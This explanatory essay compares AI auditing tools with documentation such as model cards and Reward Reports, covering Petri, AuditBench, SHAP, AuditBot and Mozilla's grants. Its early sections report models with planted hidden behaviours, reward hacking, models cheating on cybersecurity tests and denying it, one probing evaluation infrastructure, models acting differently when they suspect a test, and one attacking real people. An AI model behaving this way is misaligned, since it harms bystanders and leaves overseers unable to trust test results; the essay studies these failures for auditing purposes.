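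Petri's transcripts had mixed effects. With summaries from Petri, the agent's success at finding models that defer to users rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But its success with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. The agent tended to follow Petri's leads and explore less on its own, and its overall success rate dropped to 30.9%.

The agent's success depended as much on how a model had learned its behaviour as on the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest type, which was trained on example conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for that type. Nobody knows which type a naturally occurring fault would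 resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely in training.

The scoring is also lenient, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. An auditor facing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so false alarms matter too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But five models are a small sample, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

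Together, these results mean that finding a problem is stronger evidence than finding none. If an auditor model finds that another model flatters people, anyone can read the conversation and repeat the test. If the auditor finds nothing, the other model may be harmless, or the auditor may have missed a problem. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the agent missed the planted behaviour more than three-quarters of the time.

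### The same audit with different context

A Petri score also depends on what the auditor model knows. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on models doing programming work and varied the material they gave the auditor. The conditions included no additional material, a real codebase the auditor could browse for inspiration, and transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark.

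They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. For almost every combination they ran 20 conversations, and a panel of three judge models scored each from 1 to 10. The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete an impossible programming task. These are the average scores:

| Auditor and target | No additional material | Real codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
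|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 scored anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1 depending on the auditor and its material, so a reader who saw only one of those scores could conclude that it hardly ever cheats or that it nearly always does.

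Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, without any transcripts. The auditor had apparently learned mainly what kind of situation provokes cheating, rather than how this target behaves. The effect disappeared when they used another team's description of the same behaviour. For the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, they found no consistent effect of either kind of material.

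The codebase lowered scores in both pairs where they were high enough to fall. It may have limited the auditor to less provocative scenarios, or a more realistic task may have made the target behave better. The second explanation is more troubling because artificial tests would then exaggerate the problem.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) got a different result in an earlier paper, *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how closely audits resemble real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but reward hacking did not change significantly. When Slater and colleagues reran the same scenarios, scores fell in three of four pairs on Slater's ten-point scale. The fall was not statistically significant with Kissane's yes-or-no scoring, which may have been too coarse to detect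 a real effect.

Anyone reporting a Petri score therefore needs to name the auditor and judge models and include the material the auditor received. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting a study with several auditors. Comparing two models is more reliable when everything else stays the same, although the auditor may still suit one target better.

### Scores that measure something else

An auditing tool can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Slater and colleagues found this problem in a benchmark for sycophancy, in which a user challenges a model's answer by asking "Are you sure?". The scorer looked for apologetic language, so it would count a model as sycophantic even if the model apologised but kept its answer. The researchers added a judge to check whether the answer had changed. The résumé screener has a similar weakness, since a high rate of agreement with past employers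 shows that the model imitates them, whether or not they chose well.

Models can also get good scores by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. When a set-up mistake made one task impossible, the model tried to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure. UK AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some. A score that includes undetected cheating overstates what a model can do, so a checker needs the logs as well as the final score.

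Explanation methods raise a more basic problem, because experts disagree about what the right answer would be. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a model's score among its inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Each input's share is the average change in the expected score when that input becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known.

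Suppose a simple version of the screener gives 60 points to anyone with a long career break and 80 to everyone else. One applicant in ten has a long break, so the average score is 78. Everyone with a long break, and no one else, also lists membership of a parents' network, which the model does not use. An applicant with both features scores 60, which is 18 points below the average, and SHAP has to attribute that difference to her features.

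One version of SHAP fills in an unknown input with values from randomly chosen applicants. It assigns −18 to the career break and 0 to the network, because the model ignores the network. Another version fills in an unknown input with values that usually accompany the known ones. In this version, learning that she belongs to the network reveals that she has a career break, so the expected score falls to 60. The input learned first is assigned the whole 18-point drop, and averaging over both orders gives each input −9.

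An auditor looking for discrimination against parents would therefore get either 0 or −9 for the network, with the same model and applicant. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to both versions. The first tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a member of the network with no career break. The second attributes part of the score to an input that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who include SHAP's two inventors, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the first version suits someone who wants to know what the model does, and the second suits someone studying patterns in the data.

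In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) construct models for which Shapley values rank inputs irrelevant to a prediction above those that determine it. A high SHAP value therefore does not prove that an input mattered. An auditor can still use SHAP to find inputs worth investigating, then change those inputs directly and see whether the decision changes.

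### Models that suspect a test

Any behavioural test relies on the assumption that the system would behave the same way in real use. This assumption is reasonable for a simple résumé scorer but less safe for recent language models, which often detect that they may be in a test.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Researchers usually detect this by reading a model's written reasoning, but that method is becoming less reliable. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six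 minutes. A model with this ability may also suspect that it is being tested without writing that down.

Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an investigator with tools for reading internal activity, who found signs that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test and that this influenced a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

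Evidence is mixed on how a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a programming task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold more widely, tests of this model could make it look more honest than it is.

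Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models they studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

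Test designers can try to make scenarios harder to recognise as tests, as Anthropic did in *Petri 2.0* (2026). They can also compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, but outside auditors rarely have such records.

During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning shows that it believes nothing is real.

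## Where the line between them falls

In September 2022, Mozilla invited developers to apply for grants to build audit tools. It defined an audit tool as any resource that supports the analysis and inspection of algorithms (Mozilla, 2022). Its examples included benchmarks, crowdsourcing software and "documentation templates", so a blank model card counts as an audit tool under this definition.

Two months earlier, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) had helped launch a competition that used the term more narrowly. In the announcement, *Stanford Launches AI Audit Challenge* (2022), the organisers asked for tools that could assess whether AI systems already in use discriminate illegally. They wanted officials and journalists to be able to verify what companies say about their algorithms, which a blank documentation form does not allow. However, the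 two projects had people in common, including Deb Raji, who sat on Stanford's jury and whose research project at Mozilla the grants were meant to support.

### What auditors need besides tests

When her project began, Raji defined an audit broadly, as an evaluation with an expectation of accountability, meaning that someone may have to change or withdraw the product because of the result. Besides measuring the system, auditors therefore need something to compare the measurement with and a way to explain the result to people who can act on it.

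*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and later work divide audits into stages, and *AI auditing* (2024) makes choosing a standard a separate stage, before analysing the system's performance. The standard can be as vague as a list of principles or as precise as the four-fifths rule. Running a test script doesn't settle which standard applies, and the result can depend on it: the researcher's impact ratio of 0.85 for the résumé screener is acceptable under the four-fifths rule but would breach a company policy that promised the same treatment for identical résumés.

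Ojewale and colleagues include model cards in their survey of audit tools. Working auditors told them that they wanted more templates and predefined structures. One said that a template or checklist is "not the right answer" but that many organisations don't know where to start. Auditors also complained that companies often left out how they had sampled their data, which version of a model was running and why they had designed it that way. A completed model card or datasheet could supply much of this information.

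The objection to the wide definition is that a template does not measure anything. A model card has the same nine headings for every model, so the headings contain no information about any particular one. "Supports" is also a very loose test, since a spreadsheet or a textbook on employment law can support an audit. The definition could also mislead people, because a company that had filled in a form could truthfully say it had used an audit tool, and many readers would assume that somebody had tested the product.

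The wide definition makes sense for a funder that wants to know what auditors lack. The narrow one is more useful to an employer deciding whether to believe a claim about the screener, because the employer needs to know where the evidence came from.

### Four questions for telling them apart

None of these sources gives a way to sort the harder cases. The four questions below are an attempt at one, though others might reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

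1. **Does it produce an observation its author did not have?** The researcher did not know how many of her résumés would pass until she ran the script. The screener's maker already knew what it wrote under "intended use". A question on a form may send someone to look for an answer, such as whether applicants consented to the use of their data, but the answer then comes from the company's files.
2. **Can the result contradict the developer?** If the maker claims that 31% of men and 30% of women pass, a new test could show otherwise. The maker decides what goes on its own card, so the card will contradict the maker only by accident, for instance if two entries don't match.
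3. **Can someone else repeat it?** Another researcher could send the same 2,000 applications and compare the counts. Nobody can repeat a statement of purpose. They can only ask for it again.
4. **Does it need access to the system or to people affected by it?** A test needs the system's outputs, its past decisions or people who have used it, such as Mozilla's YouTube volunteers. Anyone can fill in a template from published papers, as card-generating software does.

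These are the answers for four borderline cases:

| | New observation | Can contradict the developer | Others can repeat it | Needs access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card with test scores | No, it reports an earlier one | Rarely, since the developer chooses what to publish | Only the test behind the scores | No |
| Reward Report | No, designers add results from elsewhere | Yes, if earlier expectations stay on record | Only the tests it reports | No |
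| Risk checklist built on incidents | Only about other systems | Not about this system's behaviour | Yes, with the same incidents and description | No |
| Weekly audit bot | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the model stays the same | Yes, black-box access |

### Test scores on a model card

A model card that reports test scores is separate from the test that produced them. The maker of the screener ran 10,000 applications through its model and then copied two percentages onto the card. The test would have produced those percentages even if the maker had never published a card, but without the test, a section of the card would have been empty.

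Adding a link to the evidence, as Hugging Face allows, makes the scores easier to check without turning the card into a test.

### Reward Reports

Some systems change because people use them. Employers might retrain the screener on hiring decisions it had influenced, and applicants might learn to write résumés that score well. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for such systems, called a reward report. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, but the proposal covers any system that its developers keep updating with new data.

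A Reward Report has six sections. Designers describe the system's basic details, what they want it to optimise and why, whom it affects, how they built it, how they evaluated it and how they plan to maintain it. They also set a date for the next review and list events that would bring it forward, such as a measurement crossing a safety threshold. A changelog records each update and what prompted it. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference from other documentation, because each new entry must refer to earlier reports.

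When it funded the project, Mozilla (2023) described Reward Reports as "an audit tool" for comparing a system's observed behaviour with its designers' assumptions and expectations. But Gilbert and colleagues call them documentation, and *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes them as a form with prompts for designers.

Suppose the screener's designers write in a Reward Report in January that they expect men and women to pass at nearly equal rates and will review the system if the gap exceeds three percentage points. In June, the logs show that 31% of men and 26% of women passed. Someone could find this five-point gap by counting decisions in the logs, without a Reward Report. But because of the January entry, the designers can't easily say they had always expected a gap of this size.

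Gilbert and colleagues hope that these documents will dissolve the distinction between specifying a system in advance and evaluating it afterwards. The documents do include both, but the January entry records what the designers thought, while the June figures come from the system, so a reader has different reasons for believing each. The designers also write both entries and could leave out the June figures.

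The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues worked with its designers to turn the published model cards and other material into a Reward Report. This raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. These questions are useful for a chatbot that learns from strangers, and no set of test prompts would have answered them, though asking them does not show what BlenderBot 3 says to people.

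### Checklists built on past incidents

Mozilla also funded AI Risk Checklists, a project from the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database. The database collects reports of harm and near harm involving AI systems. Commercial auditing firms had built their own risk checklists but kept them confidential, and the Collaborative wanted to make an open version using the database's code and records.

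Unlike a blank model card, a checklist like this contains real observations, but they are of other systems. A report that another company's hiring software favoured men would give an employer good reason to ask whether the screener does the same, but the employer could not learn the answer from that report.

More recent versions select incidents automatically. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method from Trustible that uses AI to write a short statement of the intended purpose of each system involved in an incident. It writes a similar statement for a company's planned use and looks for the closest matches. Comparing purposes works better than comparing product names, because one widely used model may appear in dozens of unrelated incidents. The method depends on what the company planning the use is willing to disclose. Kornilova and colleagues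 also warn that the database favours events that attracted media or academic attention, so finding no match is not evidence that a use is safe.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares product descriptions with 2,034 incidents from a different collection. It matches features such as the technology, the intended users and the setting, then shows the five most relevant incidents by default. It adds scenarios of how something similar might happen with the new product, and ratings for likelihood, harm and urgency.

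In a test against a generic alternative, a language model preferred RiskLens's recommendations in 86.2% of comparisons, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements against people's. The result is evidence that the recommendations look relevant, mainly to another AI system, but it does not show that the products went on to fail in those ways. RiskLens never runs the product, so if the maker described the screener as a tool for sorting files, RiskLens would look for incidents involving file sorting.

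These checklists are therefore closer to documentation. They help an auditor decide what to test, which matters a great deal when there is time for only a few tests.

### A bot that publishes something like a card

AuditBot won the award for greatest potential in Stanford's competition (Stanford HAI, *Advancing AI Audit*, 2023). In *AuditBot*, Neal Lathia says he built it to combine model cards with status pages, the web pages where software companies report whether a service is working. He objected that model cards often describe performance at a single moment, have to be updated by hand when the model changes, and are often written by the model's own developers.

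Once a week, AuditBot sends each text in a public dataset to a commercial Google service that classifies it as positive or negative. It compares the answers with the correct labels, calculates performance scores, saves a sample of the errors and publishes everything online. Lathia released the code, so anyone can run a copy.

Between October and December 2022, AuditBot detected no change in the service. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Google's model had an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for each of two free models. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or flags the wrong ones.) Lathia cautions that the comparison may be unfair, because outsiders don't know what Google trained its model on. If the training data included those reviews, the model could have scored well by memorizing them.

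AuditBot's published page resembles a model card, but AuditBot meets all four criteria for an auditing tool. Google doesn't control what the page shows, provided Google behaves honestly. Lathia points out that a company could recognise texts from a public dataset and return specially prepared answers, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

Others have since developed cheaper ways to detect that a model has changed. Providers often sell access to a fixed version, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that third parties leave these services largely unmonitored. Its method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words and can detect a single step of additional training. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026)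 needs only the model's output. Its method finds inputs for which a tiny change in the model greatly alters the mix of answers, then sends them repeatedly and checks whether that mix has shifted. This costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method.

Both methods could show that a provider changed a model it had promised to keep unchanged. Unlike AuditBot's scores, neither shows whether the new version is better or worse.

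### Differences of kind and of degree

Auditing tools differ in kind from documentation frameworks because they observe the system. A Reward Report can be long, honest and up to date, but its figures still have to come from somewhere else. Observing a system requires access to it, its outputs or the people it has affected. How much access a tool needs is a matter of degree, ranging from a few public queries to a model's internal activity.

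The other two differences are also matters of degree, and good documentation can do better on them than a bad test. A card that reports 31% and 30% on a named public dataset is easy to contradict, but it is nearly impossible to contradict one that reports only "strong performance across groups", or a test that a company runs on private data and never publishes. Repeatability also varies. Petri scores change with the auditor model, and nobody can rerun AuditBot's checks from October 2022 once Google has replaced the model those checks used.

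AuditBot's archive is therefore valuable as a record, separate from the value of the tests that filled it. The applicant the screener rejected in March would need a similar archive.

*MERCI Cards* (2026) combines auditing and documentation more deliberately, in a framework for organisations that use language models in high-stakes work. The team completes a card after every round of testing, even if it doesn't lead to a release, so that a colleague who proposes a set-up in the fifth round can see that a similar one failed in the second. Each field on the card is labelled as a "choice" (a decision by the team, with its reasons), a "record" (a fact such as a date or the model's name) or "derived" (taken straight from the test run). The team may not reinterpret derived fields when filling in the card.

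Testing combined with a card serves as both audit and documentation, and the labels let a reader classify each entry without having to classify the whole. If the screener's maker used such a card, the pass rates would be labelled as derived and the cut-off of 70 as a choice. The maker could still test the screener only on easy applications, and the pass rates would then be correct for those applications but misleading about others.

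## How funders and open-source projects divide their effort

In 2023 Mozilla funded eight projects under the heading "Auditing Tools for AI Systems". Six of them test AI systems or collect data about them, and two are mainly documentation. But when Ojewale and colleagues counted the resources available to auditors, the largest group was the one that includes model cards. Both figures are weak evidence of whether the field prefers testing or documentation, because the mix of projects depends on who could apply, and the size of the largest group depends on what the researchers included in it.

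### Mozilla's grants for AI projects

Mozilla has for many years funded open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. An earlier programme gave more than $7.8 million to over 140 projects between 2015 and 2020, an average of roughly $55,000 each (Jayasuriya, 2024, *What is the Mozilla Technology Fund?*). Mehan Jayasuriya, who runs Mozilla's new fund, writes that many funders pay mainly for new features, while the earlier programme also tried to keep projects and their teams going.

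In October 2021, Mozilla launched the Technology Fund with $300,000 for awards of up to $50,000 each (Mozilla, 2021). The first awards, for 2022, went to five projects on bias and transparency in AI. At the launch, Jayasuriya argued that the field needed better practices for transparency and documentation. But Jayasuriya's *2022 Funding Theme* describes results only from tools that examine systems from outside. These tools exposed how TikTok suppressed and promoted content in response to the war in Ukraine, gave people a view into its recommendations, checked text from the language model GPT-3 for sexism, and let developers test voice technology for bias.

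For 2023 Mozilla chose a narrower theme for its Technology Fund. According to NGOBOX's *Applications Invited for Mozilla Technology Fund*, a copy of the call for proposals, Mozilla had deliberately kept the first round broad and now wanted to concentrate on open-source auditing tools. With help from two of its fellows, Deb Raji and Abeba Birhane, it had judged these tools to be "currently underfunded". It pointed out that outside inspectors check food and cars, while few mechanisms exist to hold AI systems to account, even when they affect people's jobs, health or finances. Mozilla was comparing AI with other industries and did not claim that auditing tools deserved money more than model cards did.

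These are the eight projects, sorted by what they mainly produce:

| Project | Team | What the team planned | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Harness | BigScience | More test data, with human judgements, for summaries in several languages | Test results |
| Zeno | Carnegie Mellon University | Software with a visual interface for exploring how a model behaves | Test results |
| CrossOver | Check First | Devices that simulate users of social media and search services | Field data |
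| AI Forensics | Tracking Exposed | Easier tools for studying recommendations on TikTok and YouTube | Field data |
| Countering Tenant Screening | Wonyoung So | A way to collect screening reports and the experiences of rejected renters | Field data |
| Gigbox | Workers' Algorithm Observatory | A way for gig workers to pool data on platforms such as Uber and DoorDash | Field data |
| Reward Reports | GEESE, a group of graduate researchers | Documentation for systems that change through use | Documents |
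| AI Risk Checklists | Responsible AI Collaborative | Open checklists based on past incidents | Documents |

Collecting field data takes equipment and people as well as code. According to Mozilla, CrossOver planned to add 14 monitoring devices in volunteers' homes across seven French-speaking countries. The devices record what a platform recommends to a simulated user, and the team compares these recommendations with the data the platform gives researchers. If the two differ, researchers who rely on the official data may be studying recommendations that users never see.

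AI Forensics had already released most of its tools, but the team had not tested or documented the code well, and other researchers found it hard to work with. Part of this "auditing tools" grant therefore went towards writing instructions for using the software. These instructions don't record facts about an AI model, but outsiders need them to repeat a test.

Mozilla's funding was small. Eight awards of $50,000 would total $400,000, more than the $300,000 in the call. If Mozilla kept to $300,000, the average award was at most $37,500. Mozilla may have spent more, since Jayasuriya later put the annual budget at $300,000 to $500,000. Even $500,000 would employ only a few software engineers for a year.

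Mozilla's next theme was environmental justice. It cited the climate emergency as the reason in a call reproduced by Granted AI, a website that lists grants. Most of the nine projects Mozilla lists for 2024 use AI to monitor the environment, for example to track methane or forecast air quality. Two of the nine, CodeCarbon and Zeus, measure the emissions or energy use of computing itself, so they could still help someone audit an AI system.

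Auditing tools were thus the main theme for one year. The fund picks a new theme every year, so the change doesn't show that Mozilla thought it had solved the problem or had lost interest in it. Still, the reason makes little practical difference to a team with a tool to maintain.

### How the entry rules favoured software

Applicants to Mozilla's 2023 call needed a product or working prototype, a core team and an open-source licence, according to the copy on NGOBOX. Another grant-listing site, fundsforNGOs, adds that Mozilla would not consider policy or research projects but would consider software based on research, such as a program that made existing measures of bias easier to use. Development Diaries' *Apply* lists the same prototype requirement for the first awards.

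Mozilla repeated the ban on policy and research projects in its call for the 2024 awards. It relaxed the prototype rule so that a team with only an idea could apply if it had a good record.

In 2022, a team seeking Mozilla funding to improve the checking of résumé screeners would have had an easier case with an auditing tool than with research on documentation. A rough script that sent paired résumés to a screener and counted how many passed would have been a working prototype. A team that had spent a year asking employers and rejected applicants what a model card for hiring software should contain would have had to persuade Mozilla that a two-page form was a product.

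An application for a documentation template might have succeeded. Mozilla's definition of an audit tool included such templates, and its call also allowed "design concepts". Reward Reports won an award after its team had worked on it for about a year. But the call's three sample projects were all software (a tool for crowdsourcing data, an observatory for journalists and a utility for developers), so a team with a template could reasonably have decided not to apply.

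The rules also fit the fund's purpose, which Jayasuriya describes as giving back to the open-source community that Mozilla came from. Mozilla was choosing among open-source projects, so it never had to decide whether money would do more good in documentation or testing.

The six-to-two split in Mozilla's awards probably reflects the rules and the applicants more than any view about the value of documentation. Inferring a preference would require knowing how many good documentation projects applied and lost, and Mozilla's announcements name only the winners. There were also only eight awards, and the community was small enough for the same group to win repeatedly. Tracking Exposed took part in two of the five projects that Mozilla lists for 2022, then won again in 2023 with AI Forensics.

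### A survey of 435 tools

The 2023 awards were also meant to contribute to Open Source Audit Tooling, Raji's project at Mozilla. Mozilla tasked the project with finding out what tools and resources auditors need and how to encourage people to build them. It focused on open-source tools partly because shared software can help a new community agree on its vocabulary and norms.

The project began with a survey of existing tools, which became the study by Ojewale and colleagues. They started with 148 tools, 79 of which they knew from their own work. The others came from interviews, academic papers and earlier surveys. They then ran Google searches that combined each category of tool with words such as "audit" and "fairness". They read the results of each search 30 at a time and stopped after two pages in a row without a specific tool. They also interviewed 35 people who work on audits.

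The version published in 2025 sorts 435 tools into seven stages of an audit:

| Stage | Examples | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | Statements of principle, checklists, model cards | 194 | 45% |
| Analysing performance | Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360, SHAP | 126 | 29% |
| Discovering harms | AI Incident Database, bug bounties | 43 | 10% |
| Collecting data | Scrapers, data donation, simulated users | 43 | 10% |
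| Advocacy | Gigbox, legal databases | 14 | 3% |
| Transparency infrastructure | Access to a system that its operator provides | 13 | 3% |
| Communicating results | Software for visualising datasets | 2 | Under 1% |

Ojewale and colleagues apparently based their more detailed figures on a slightly smaller set of 390 tools. Only 8% of the standards tools in that set contained any code or data, while most tools in every other stage did. Nearly half of the tools offered to auditors are therefore text about how to judge a system, and very few of those can run a test.

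Documentation frameworks are a minority of the standards tools, which make up nearly half of the smaller set. Of the 184 standards tools, 75 are statements of principle and similar documents, 41 are checklists or other self-assessments, and six are methods for setting standards together with the people affected. The remaining 60 or so include documentation templates, services that track regulations, and guidance on audit methods. A statement of principle such as "our AI will be fair" does not record anything about a particular model.

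The same set contains about 170 tools for analysing performance, collecting data or giving auditors access. If all of these count as testing tools, they probably outnumber documentation templates by nearly three to one or more, even though the templates belong to the largest group in the set.

A count of tools is also a poor measure of effort. It gives a two-page statement of principles the same weight as Selenium, a widely used set of programs for controlling a web browser. The researchers also searched harder for rare kinds of tool than for common ones, because they wanted to define the rare kinds well. So the real imbalance between, for example, standards and advocacy may be larger than it appears in the table.

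The survey does not independently confirm Mozilla's view that auditing tools lacked money, because Raji and Birhane helped Mozilla reach that view and also co-wrote the survey. Still, it would be hard to portray them as opponents of documentation. Raji co-wrote "Model Cards for Model Reporting" with Mitchell, Gebru and others, and all three also worked on "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", which proposed a process for internal audits.

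### Companies, non-profits and open licences

78% of the tools were free and open source. This share varied widely by stage, largely because different organisations built the tools for each one. Companies built 75% of the transparency infrastructure, such as interfaces through which outsiders can query a model, and 25% of that infrastructure was open source. Among tools for collecting data, 19% were built by companies and 74% were open source.

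Because operators control their systems, only they can offer official access to their models or records. Researchers and journalists who can't get that access, or don't trust it, write their own software to observe the system from outside. Some of the interviewed auditors worried that a company could choose which data to share, or would give access only to people likely to praise its product.

Proprietary tools made up 30% of those for analysing performance and 42% of those that explain a model's decisions, compared with 22% of all tools. When a developer keeps the method secret, outsiders can't check how the software calculated a fairness score. The two versions of SHAP show that defensible calculations can give different answers about whether an input mattered at all.

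Very large companies built a disproportionate share of the most popular performance tools. Ojewale and colleagues found that these tools often focused on a few technical definitions of fairness and left out whether the product worked. For example, a hiring screener could reject men and women at equal rates while choosing applicants almost at random.

More tools of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop paper that draws on the same survey, argues that even evaluation tools often work in only one language and ignore the setting in which people use a model. The Evaluation Harness project planned to use its Mozilla grant for tests in several languages, which would address part of this gap.

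### Who maintains the tools in 2026

Large or specialised organisations now support several of the best-known testing tools. UK AISI maintains Inspect, Meridian Labs publishes the current version of Anthropic's Petri, and the non-profit EleutherAI is responsible for the Language Model Evaluation Harness. The Linux Foundation hosts IBM's AI Fairness 360.

Documentation has similar support from Hugging Face, a commercial business that maintains a model card template. Its website becomes easier to search when developers fill in the template. Government and non-profit bodies, meanwhile, maintain testing tools. The division of labour between these organisations does not depend on whether the work is documentation or testing.

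The division of effort may follow the organisations' interests. Anthropic builds language models, so it has an obvious use for a tool that looks for deception in them. No comparable company has an obvious reason to pay for software that collects tenant-screening reports from rejected renters, so projects like that are more likely to depend on grants.

Recent grant calls still favour finished products. Granted AI's *Mozilla Is Funding AI That Strengthens Democracy* describes a 2026 call for $50,000 awards that required applicants to have a functional prototype with some users, and to open their source code or show how they would do so. The theme was AI that protects democracy, and the examples included "algorithmic accountability dashboards", so the maker of an auditing tool with a clear connection to democracy could have applied. Proposals were due in March for a programme starting in June.

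Auditing remains a separate topic in Mozilla's fellowships. According to Granted AI, Mozilla wants fellows who will make AI systems transparent and accountable to the people they affect, partly through technical auditing tools. A fellowship pays for a person's work, so it might suit someone who wants to design a better documentation template but has no prototype.

Universities are also building tools. University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* announces an open-source workbench from a project the university leads. The designers want people without much background in AI to be able to audit an application in depth. That would help involve the people an AI system affects, a need that Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees raised repeatedly.

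### Why spending is a poor guide to priorities

Suppose a funder thinks a new template and a new scraper are equally valuable. The template costs $20,000 to write and almost nothing to keep online. The scraper costs $50,000 to build and $30,000 a year to repair as websites change. After five years, the funder has spent about $20,000 on the template and $200,000 on the scraper. Someone who looked only at the budget would wrongly conclude that the funder valued the scraper ten times as much.

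These figures are invented, but audit tools do need upkeep. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that scrapers "break all the time" and take a huge amount of work to maintain. Platforms can also raise the price of their data or close off access, as Reddit and Twitter did. An auditor suggested putting expiry dates on tools so that people would not rely on outdated ones. Others asked for funders willing to support maintenance for longer. A 12-month award pays for a new version but not for repairs after the award ends.

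Templates also need some upkeep. For example, a form written for simple classifiers may need new questions for an AI agent. Filling in the forms takes more work, which falls to developers. If 10,000 developers each spent three hours on a model card, that would total 30,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work. This time would not appear in the budget of the organisation that paid for the template.

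A grant can also be a sign that an area is neglected. Mozilla supported auditing tools because it thought too few others were paying for them. A funder that believes documentation matters more might still give its next $50,000 to testing if companies already paid their own staff to write model cards. Two of the four projects in the 2023 awards collected field data, compared with only a tenth of the tools in the survey. This is what one would expect from a funder trying to fill gaps, though four projects are too few to prove it.

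Funders and projects could set priorities better by comparing what the money achieves. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluate such tools. Most assessed whether people found a tool usable, and few assessed whether it changed how developers built their systems. A fairness toolkit could do well in such an evaluation because engineers found it easy to install, even if none of them altered a model as a result.

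The evidence on documentation has similar gaps. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications on documenting datasets and observed that little is known about what motivates the design of documentation tools or what hinders their adoption. Eight years after the first proposals, a funder would struggle to tell whether a new template, training for people who fill in existing ones, or a law requiring them would do the most good. Comparing any of these with another year of support for a scraper would be just as hard.

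### Finding harms and acting on results

Model cards and test scripts are useful only after someone has picked a system to examine. A person rejected by résumé-screening software may not know that the employer used it, let alone who made it. The survey found 43 tools for discovering harms, including incident databases, but these databases mostly record harm that has already happened and often rely on second-hand reports. Several auditors wanted companies to be required to disclose which AI systems they use, which versions and for what purpose. Such a requirement would need a law, and Mozilla's fund did not accept policy projects.

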